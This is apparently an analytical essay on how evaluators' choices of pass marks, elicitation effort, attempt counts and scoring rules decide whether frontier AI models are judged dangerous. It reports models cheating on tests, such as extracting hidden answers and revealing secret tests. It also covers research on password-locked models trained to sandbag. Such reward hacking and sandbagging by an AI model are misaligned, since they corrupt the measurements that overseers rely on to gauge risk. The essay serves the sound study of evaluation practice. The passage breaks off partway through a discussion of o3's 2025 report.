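# How technical staff's choices in testing and interpretation decide whether an AI model is judged dangerous

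## How a test result becomes a verdict that a model is dangerous

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities before they release it. They check whether it can help with biological or chemical weapons, break into computer systems, or do AI research without people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy that states which abilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, some laws are now based partly on such frameworks, including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

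The company publishes a system card with each new model, a long report that gives test results and a verdict on each dangerous ability. Executives sign the verdict, but before it reaches them, researchers have chosen the tasks, decided how hard to push the model to perform, set the score that counts as worrying, and decided how to describe unclear results. Outsiders can't easily tell how much those choices determine the verdict.

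### From a threat to a release

The process starts with a description of a threat, such as someone with a science degree using a model to produce a known pathogen. From such descriptions, a company derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must strengthen safeguards or halt. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

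A threshold written in words can't be tested directly, so staff build indicator tests, which have a measurable pass mark that stands in for the threshold (OpenAI's framework calls such marks "indicator" thresholds). Staff then try to get the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, which is called elicitation. Part of this work is the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A scoring rule then turns the model's output into a number. Staff write up the numbers together with other evidence, senior people sign off, and safeguards follow from the verdict.

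Researchers outside the companies describe the middle of this chain similarly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, give four steps: list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and act if it succeeds. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* also includes a final step, extrapolation, in which the developer reasons from the proxy task back to the risk. This step is easy to overlook because a test score can be mistaken for a finding about the risk.

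The verdict affects how a company releases a model. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and so adopted stronger safeguards for the release. Anthropic instead gives different users different access. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one model under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

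At Anthropic the tie between threshold and consequence has loosened over time. The company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, as GovAI recounts. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could go out if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or if the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), each threshold heads a row with the company's own plans in one column and recommendations for the whole industry in another, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the latter alone. Some hard consequences remain. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, it must obtain a full external review of any risk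 report on that model with significant redactions. (Risk reports are its periodic assessments of catastrophic risk across all its models.)

### One threshold, from its wording to a number

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, shows how many choices lie between a test result and a verdict. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". None of these terms is quantified, so staff have to decide how much help is significant and what to compare it with, such as a search engine, a textbook or last year's model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, again two forms of one model, records how staff made these decisions that September.

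Staff first had to choose which kinds of evidence to collect. Experts and non-experts tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated what they got. Anthropic also uses uplift trials, which compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. It allows itself to skip these trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the people who would run them judge that the results are unlikely to change the assessment.

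Then there are the automated tests, with these pass marks and results for Mythos 5.1:

| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the acquisition of a pathogen, task 1 | above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Planning the acquisition of a pathogen, task 2 | above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the average of human experts | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that slips past the screening of gene-synthesis companies | all 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | all 5 criteria for 1 pathogen |

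The threshold for the virology questions has a basis outside the company, because it comes from human experts' scores on the same test. The 0.80 threshold for the planning tasks is a round number, and the model passed it by 0.01 on the first task. If the threshold had been 0.85, the model would have failed the first planning task and passed the second.

Staff also had to choose which model to test. Anthropic saves snapshots during training, among them "helpful-only" ones without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Because refusals depress the scores on CB-1 tasks, Anthropic took several of them from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Even that one occasionally refused or underperformed, and the company judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. (The card's own summary has all the evaluations running on the final snapshot, which is hard to square with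 this.)

The scoring software matters as well. Anthropic had just updated its version of the virology questions to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 under the old version and 0.55 under the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, and both models scored well above the pass mark of 0.221 under either version. If the pass mark had been 0.57, however, Opus 5 would have passed only under the old version and Mythos 5 only under the new one.

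Anthropic says the DNA test's automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that would never produce a functioning virus. The company intends to drop the test.

The model passed three of the four marks, and no formula combines them. Anthropic gave its verdict in several passages of prose that vary in confidence. The executive summary reads "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". In the summary of findings, Anthropic is more guarded, writing that it is difficult to be fully confident either way and that it has "conservatively" treated earlier, weaker models as having the capabilities. The weakest version, that the model "may cross" the threshold, comes after the test results. Little depended on the wording this time, because the CB-1 safeguards were already in place from earlier models. Anthropic remarks that in such cases it may spend less time on whether a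 model has crossed a threshold. If a model's safeguards did not exist yet, the choice between "has" and "may" could decide whether its release is delayed.

### Why a failed test says less than a passed one

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the testers may have used a poor prompt, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do, never an upper one. They cite a model that exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one study and 71% after other researchers gave it a better scaffold. The 5% figure reflects under-elicitation, which means that a score understates a model because the testers did too little to draw out its abilities.

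This is awkward for safety frameworks, because a company usually wants to rule out a threshold, meaning to conclude from test results that its model has not reached it. A low score supports that conclusion only under certain assumptions, which Barnett and Thiergart set out in *Declare and Justify*. The testers must have thought of every route to harm that matters. The proxy task must be a necessary part of the dangerous task, so that nobody could carry out the dangerous task with a model that fails the proxy. And the testers must have drawn out the model's real ability. The score cannot confirm any of these assumptions. They are judgements about coverage and effort, and the people who designed and ran the tests are best placed to make them.

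Passing an indicator test also does not prove that a model has crossed the threshold. It proves only that the model can do the tested task, which is a stand-in for the dangerous one. For example, a DNA fragment that fools a screening program may still be biologically useless. The tests work best as a filter for identifying which models need a closer look because they passed. When a model falls far short, its developer can make a fairly simple case that it is below the threshold.

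Redwood Research thinks it is relatively simple to judge whether testers have tried hard enough when the concern is misuse by people, at least while the model and its surroundings stay fixed. The testers have to be better at using the model than the likely attackers, but they do not have to find its true limit, and a company can compare the two groups by labour and skill. A team of a hundred full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try, and its members are probably more skilled. Barnett and Thiergart accept the principle but think current testing very likely misses routes to harm or leaves abilities hidden. They also point out that attackers who steal a model would work on nearly equal terms with the testers. The disagreement is therefore largely about how hard companies actually try. It is deeper for models that might cause harm on their own account, because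 there is no human attacker to outdo and a model might underperform on purpose.

In October 2024, according to the changelog in the current version of its policy, Anthropic removed a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer between the tested model and the threshold. It replaced them with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. The policy's public page (Anthropic, 2026) records that the company disclosed the same month that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. That may well have been right, but the company was judging the effect of flaws in its own testing.

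Tests can also become saturated as models improve. Once models score near or above the mark on a test, developers can no longer use it to rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that the model had roughly reached the marks below which the company had planned to simply rule out its threshold for automated research. Anthropic ruled the threshold out anyway, based mainly on staff impressions and an internal survey. On its policy page, Anthropic calls such assessments "more subjective than we would like".

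### Who signs, and what reaches them

Anthropic's procedure, in force since 8 July 2026, is the most detailed. According to Anthropic, in-house subject experts assess the risks and draft the risk report, and colleagues then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, receive both the draft and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, are told of the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

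The Opus 4.6 card says that, under the previous version of the policy, teams called Bio, Cyber and Takeoff Intel tested the model and wrote a report, and a team called Alignment Stress Testing criticised the report. The critics could therefore give the officer and the chief executive a dissenting view, but they were technical staff too. Anthropic deliberately keeps the board at a distance from the tests. When it gave up tests specified in advance in October 2024, it argued that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

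The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, sits between the testers and the executives. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the group receives one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the risk that remains, and recommends for or against deployment. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

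OpenAI was revising this arrangement during 2026. In May OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to match its practices to new laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself. OpenAI still used the Preparedness Framework to rate Astra two weeks later. By the end of September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was also working on a framework for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Who does the assessing is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026)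 in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left approval to corporate governance bodies, including an internal AGI Safety Council, and named no individual officer as the decision-maker.

### Do the staff decide, or do they inform?

Leaders formally decide whether a model is dangerous, but the claim examined here is that the staff who design and interpret the tests decide in effect. Executives receive a score after other people have chosen the task, the model snapshot, the amount of effort and the pass mark. They cannot quickly rerun the tests, and much of the criticism they read comes from the testers' colleagues. If a defensible change to one of those choices would have reversed the verdict, the person who made that choice did more to determine the verdict than the executive who approved it.

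The rival claim is that leaders decide and staff only inform them. Leaders control the terms of that decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, the board approves them, and the officer decides how to interpret the policy. The company reworded its threshold for automated research twice between April and July 2026. Leaders also control budgets and release dates, and they can ask for more tests. They may also influence staff less visibly, if staff come to know which conclusions will be welcome.

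Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long newsletter reviews of system cards, describes a process that doesn't quite fit either claim. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he calls Anthropic's threshold verdicts "a function of vibes": the company gathers data, sees the numbers rise a little, and then decides whether this crosses a line. He thinks the decisions are mostly good, though he disputes the one on automated research. He complains that, for the biology tests, nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have triggered the next threshold. If no particular number would have, the people who design the tests have less power than the first claim implies, and the people who interpret the evidence as a whole have more. Those interpreters could be the staff who draft the report or the executives who read it.

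If a verdict flipped under another reasonable pass mark or a stronger scaffold, and the people who signed had never seen that alternative, this would support the claim that staff decide the verdict. The claim that leaders decide would gain support if they had overruled a recommendation, sent a report back, or changed a threshold's wording after the results were in. It would also gain support if the verdict stayed the same under every choice the staff could sensibly have made. A long run of approvals is weak evidence, since leaders sign whether they agree with the staff or merely defer to them.

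OpenAI first thought the Astra model might reach the Critical level, ran additional evaluations, and then concluded that it did. The new results may have decided the verdict, or leaders may have already decided and wanted the extra tests to complete the record. To tell which, we would need to know who asked for the tests and what would have happened if they had not shown Critical capability.

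## How effort, sampling and scoring change a capability score

If technical staff's choices decide whether a model is judged dangerous, different choices should lead to different verdicts on the same model. Researchers can check this by keeping the model fixed and changing the test. Some changes have moved scores by a few points, and others have moved them far enough to cross almost any pass mark.

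### What testers can do, and what it costs

The easiest step is to improve the prompt, which takes hours or days of a researcher's time and hardly any computing. Testers can ask the model to reason in writing or to split the task into parts, or they can put a few worked examples before the question (few-shot prompting). They can also write the opening words of the model's answer (prefilling), so that it continues from there instead of refusing. Prefilling needs no examples or training, and it recovers part of an ability that a model has learned to hide, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

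Tools and scaffolds take more work, because someone has to write the software. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, built four scaffolds of increasing complexity over about a year. The simplest let the model run commands and Python code. The most complex had the model propose eight actions at every step and a second model pick the best one. METR trained that second model on 8,947 human ratings, and running it roughly doubled the amount of text the system processed per step.

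The computing needed rises in proportion to the number of attempts. Extra attempts take almost no staff time if software can check the answers, but a great deal if experts must read each one, as they must with a plan for making a pathogen.

Fine-tuning, or further training, requires a set of good answers or a way to grade answers, as well as access that outsiders often lack. METR could fine-tune OpenAI's models only through a public service that offered one type of training, and it thought full access might have given substantially stronger results.

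These techniques help with different tasks, which makes them hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), cites research that puts the gains from elicitation at five to twenty times the training compute. If that's right, a team that skips elicitation may in effect be reporting the score of a model trained with a fifth of the computing, or less.

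### Counting attempts

Testers often let a model try a task several times and count the task as solved if any attempt works. They then report pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Suppose that a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, so:

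pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task 20% of the time scores 20% if it gets one attempt. If it gets twelve attempts and only one has to succeed, it scores about 93%, because the chance of failing all twelve is 0.8^12, or about 7%. If the pass mark is 50%, the model fails with three attempts, which give 49%, and passes with four, which give 59%. OpenAI has used twelve attempts in its cybersecurity tests.

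A real test has many tasks, and the formula applies to each of them separately. This matters because very different models can have the same average on a single attempt:

| How the model's successes are spread | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| It solves every task 20% of the time | 20% | 59% | 93% |
| It solves half the tasks 40% of the time and the rest never | 20% | 44% | 49.9% |
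| It always solves a fifth of the tasks and never the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Readers can't work out from a single-attempt average what the score would have been with more attempts. The company would have to publish the results for each task.

The right k depends on the threat. Someone attacking a computer system can often retry easily and see when an attempt has worked, so a high k is realistic. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory may lose weeks with each failure and may not know which of several protocols is the good one, so a single attempt is more realistic. Some plans also require every step to succeed, which makes overall success less likely. A model that completes each of twelve steps 80% of the time completes all twelve in only 7% of tries.

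Testers can also miss rare successes if they make too few attempts. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who makes 500 attempts has a more than 99% chance of at least one. The tester can therefore accurately report zero successes and still learn very little about what that attacker could achieve.

### How much better elicitation has raised scores

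In March 2024, METR made an early attempt to measure the effect of elicitation. It assembled 195 moderately difficult tasks, such as building a small web service, repairing a broken server and answering hard science questions using a browser. It ran versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on these tasks, allowing up to 500,000 tokens (fragments of text) per task. METR intended this limit to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed. Scores had levelled off by that point, so a higher limit would probably have changed little.

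Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, the model completed 5% of the tasks with METR's simple scaffold. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% with the same kind of scaffold. METR then added better tools, better prompts and the model that chose among eight actions, and reached 38%. The last two figures each had a margin of error of 6 points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

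The jump from 5% to 30% was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. A company that tests an early snapshot of a model could therefore miss most of what the released version can do. METR's own gain of 8 points was much smaller, and METR took it as tentative evidence that it is hard to make a competently fine-tuned model far more capable. But two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of LangChain's ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. It seems easier to lower a score by accident than to raise it on purpose, and an accidentally low score makes a model look safer than it is. A year later, critics suspected this kind of under-elicitation in the tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

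METR said the gains it measured might be too large, because it had partly selected tasks on which its agents showed some success and had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The gains might also be too small, because it left out several obvious techniques and its tasks weren't especially dangerous. OpenAI had probably already trained its models for ordinary office and coding work, so there may have been more room for improvement on weapons or hacking. The models are also very old now, and the gains may not be the same size for models trained heavily to use tools.

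### Testing the testers with hidden abilities

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, so testers can't tell how much of it they have found. Some researchers avoid this problem by building models with known abilities that they have deliberately hidden. They usually train a password-locked model, which answers well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. They measure the model's real ability with the password, and other people then try to bring out that ability without the password.

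*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good answers was often enough to recover an ability that a model had been trained to hide, even when the answers came from a narrow field. Reinforcement learning also often worked when no good answers were available but someone could judge the model's attempts, though it was less reliable.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made hidden abilities harder to recover by adding "circuit breaking" to password-locked models. This trains the model's internal representations, and not only its output, to differ when the password is missing. They then tried prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs. On multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the hidden ability in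 models with and without circuit breaking, combinations of techniques worked better than single ones, and steering failed. On programming problems, which require the model to write a whole solution, prompting no longer worked on the circuit-broken models, and only methods that trained the model further succeeded. The same effort with prompts could therefore uncover a dangerous ability in a multiple-choice test and miss it in an open-ended one, and many of the abilities that safety frameworks cover are open-ended.

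In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic set two teams of three or four people against each other. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged (concealed their true ability) by underperforming unless they saw a password. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify those models using prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal signals. It classified one of the five models correctly. It then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two correctly.

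The testers were much better at recovering hidden abilities than at telling which models were sandbagging. When they trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the same test, it regained its full performance every time. Training on other tests did not work, and neither did training the model not to refuse, although that had helped with the programming problems in *The Elicitation Game*. Some honest models also scored higher after training on one correct answer, which is why the testers found it so hard to tell the two kinds apart. This may be the most important result for ordinary testing, because it suggests that even a model that isn't sandbagging may be able to do more than its first score shows.

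Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this kind of training before they rely on a score, but they warn against reading too much into its success. All their sandbagging models came from one base model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and the tests had clear right answers. A password-locked model may also be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for its own reasons. Redwood Research also worries that human examples may teach a model the wrong way to work. In one set of AI research tasks, models checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. If a model does best with methods no person would use, training it to imitate people could hold its score down.

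### Failures that testers may forgive

After elicitation, testers must decide what to do with failed runs. A model may have failed because it lacked the skill or because the software cut off its instructions. METR's published guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them.

METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small fix would remove it on almost any task. Examples include refusals, crashes, faulty scoring and a model giving up with most of its budget unused. METR tells testers to fix the problem and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Testers should try to reduce these on a separate set of practice tasks, but must let them stand in the final test. "Tradeoffs" are habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others, such as checking every step so carefully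 that the budget runs out. Testers may treat these as either spurious or real.

Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 runs, refuses in 15 and fails in the other 45 for lack of skill. If the testers count the refusals as failures, the score is 40%. If they drop them, it is 40 out of 85, or 47%. If they count them as successes, as METR's guidelines allow, it is 55%. If the threshold for raising an alarm is 50%, only the last method reaches it.

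METR lets testers use this discretion to raise a score but not to lower it. If a score clearly falls after testers exclude or repeat runs, METR treats the drop as a sign that someone is gaming the test. The guidelines also ask for a written explanation of every run that fell short, so that an outsider could read the transcripts and check how testers sorted the runs. METR said it had not yet carried out a full evaluation under these rules and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

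UK AISI's checklist covers more of the process but prescribes less about individual runs. Researchers are supposed to define a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They should then fix glaring failures, confirm that the model has suitable tools, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also record attempts that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats the more intuitive parts as norms that are still changing. A checklist like this makes it easier to see what a team did, but it can't settle when the team should stop.

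### When the model cheats

Models sometimes get the right result in a way the testers did not intend. NIST, the US government's standards institute, collected examples in late 2025. Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught some models looking up the answers online. Their scores fell by about 15% once it blocked the site that hosted many of the tests. On a popular programming test, models searched the project's history and found information from after the bug was fixed. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common tests, and some leading models cheated on them in a majority of cases.

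NIST argues that evaluators should judge a run by whether it violated their intent, regardless of whether the model knew it was breaking a rule, because the violation spoils the measurement either way. This is sensible, but the people who wrote the task must then say what they intended, sometimes after they have seen the result.

The largest published effect of this choice comes from METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long people need for the same task. It is often misread as the time for which a model can work alone, and METR (2026) has had to correct this. To estimate it, METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths and fits a line:

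log(P / (1 − P)) = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, b is the steepness of the line and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so P is one half. Because task lengths are on a logarithmic scale, a modest change in success rates can move the horizon a long way. Suppose b is 0.5 and a new scoring rule adds 1 to the left-hand side at every task length. The success rate at the old horizon rises from 50% to 73%, and the horizon becomes four times as long.

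In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it published the alternatives as well:

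| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three rows use the same model and the same runs, yet the last estimate is at least 24 times the first. The scoring rule also changes how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. That rule also puts Sol below Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Under either of the other rules, Sol would rank above both models.

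There is a good case for the standard rule of counting these runs as failures, because a model that copies an answer has not shown that it can do the task. But it might have solved the task honestly if the loophole had not been there. Leaving the runs out avoids guessing either way, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most, which explains the very wide interval. Counting the runs as successes is hard to defend in a test of software engineering. It is easier to defend if the worry is hacking, since breaking into the test environment takes hacking skill.

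For a company that wants to rule out a threshold, the standard rule is the least cautious of the three because it gives the lowest score. METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can change how often a model cheats, so the people who write them can affect the score before anyone applies a scoring rule.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and from the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors, and so concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. Because METR set the figures aside, the choice of scoring rule did not decide its verdict. Under a framework with a fixed threshold of, say, 50 hours, METR could not have set them aside, and the scoring rule could have decided the verdict.

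### How far reasonable analysts can differ

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) measured this kind of discretion in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* by giving 29 teams the same football data and asking whether referees were more likely to send off dark-skinned players than light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93). The teams had made different but defensible choices about which other factors to account for and which statistical model to use, and neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the spread. They had no product to release and, unlike the staff who test an AI model, did not decide what data to collect. However, the effect in the football data was small, and analysts have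 much less room to disagree when a model is far above or far below a pass mark.

Later analyses of time horizons show a similar spread, even without any cheating. METR sets the human time for each task by averaging the times of people who succeeded and ignoring those who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking the failures into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times are systematically off by as much as individual people differ, horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from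 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The number of tasks also limits what a score can show. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could train for them, perhaps without meaning to. The Decoder counts only five tasks of 16 hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the estimate literally.

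Defenders of the time horizons reply that the trend over several years is solid even if individual estimates are flawed. ErnestScribbler's results support them, since the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A stable trend is useful to forecasters, but much less so to a company whose safety framework requires it to decide whether a particular model is above or below a threshold.

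METR's newest work relies more on human judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, a model designs a new test for AI systems and METR's researchers grade the design. They considered none of the designs useful, but rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

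Tasks like these are closer to real research, and a model can't pass them by finding a hidden answer file. But the score is a colleague's opinion, and when that opinion is "borderline", a slightly stricter grader could have scored the same work below the threshold.

### How much effort is enough

Companies can fairly reply that elicitation has to stop somewhere, because testers can always try another prompt or another week of training. Unlimited elicitation might also overstate what most users could do, since few have a specialist team, a custom scaffold and a large computing budget. METR's guidelines limit the target to abilities that "plausible" amounts of further work could bring out, and testers must judge what is plausible.

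One way to decide how hard testers should try is Anthropic's rule of matching the efforts of potential adversaries. UK AISI takes a similar approach and notes that malicious users differ in how well they can apply elicitation techniques, whether they know enough to recognise a good answer, and how much computing they can pay for. A test meant to represent a lone amateur could then reasonably use fewer attempts and simpler tools than one meant to represent a government. This seems like the right approach, but it still involves discretion, because whoever describes the attacker before testing largely determines how hard the testers try.

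Some recent evidence suggests that good test scores overstate what people get from models in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, although two were at the top of its own index of AI capabilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons implied by public tests with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, he estimates that the horizons from public tests are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He inferred those horizons from scores on a general index instead of measuring them, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain.

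This evidence is mostly about the difference between tidy test tasks and messy real work, and only partly about elicitation. It also describes typical use, whereas a safety framework focuses on the most capable few among a very large number of users, who have time and can choose the tasks the model does best. Redwood Research concedes that no company's testers can substitute for the whole community of machine-learning researchers, who will keep finding better techniques after a model's release. It proposes that companies repeat their tests as those techniques improve. This works as long as the model stays on the company's servers, where the company can add safeguards or withdraw it. If thieves take the model or the company publishes it for download, the first round of testing has to allow for better techniques that people discover later.

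METR also suggests a way to check afterwards whether a team did enough. The testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and don't think another team could do significantly better, and then another team tries to.

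## The 2025 reports on o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Between February and April 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each released a leading model and concluded that it was still below the thresholds that would call for much stronger safeguards. That June, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that readers couldn't draw such conclusions from the published test results. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website about what AI companies do for safety. All three models are now obsolete, and the companies have since changed several verdicts.

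The article mixes three distinct complaints. Sometimes a company gave no reason for thinking that its scores meant the model was safe. Sometimes it gave a reason but named no result that would have changed its mind. Often it disclosed so little about prompts, tools and attempts that an outsider couldn't judge how well the tests elicited the model's abilities.

None of this proves that a verdict was wrong. Meta once reported low scores on some hacking tests, and other researchers raised the score on one set from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. Stein-Perlman doesn't think Meta's model was dangerous, but thinks Meta's tests gave the company no grounds for saying it wasn't.

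### o3: expert scores and a verdict about novices

OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological risk concerns novices. A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help them create known biological threats. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published in April 2025, staff reported four tests:

| Test | Format | Human comparison | o3's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the five stages of making a biological weapon | Long written answers, graded by another model | None | Above 20% at every stage |
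| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions with images, one right answer each | Average 40% | 59% |
| ProtocolQA, on faulty laboratory protocols | 108 questions with short written answers | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below 54% in every version, and below 42% in all but one |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between 63% and 80% |

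OpenAI said that the first test was reaching saturation. It also said that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. Its Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 was not High in any category.

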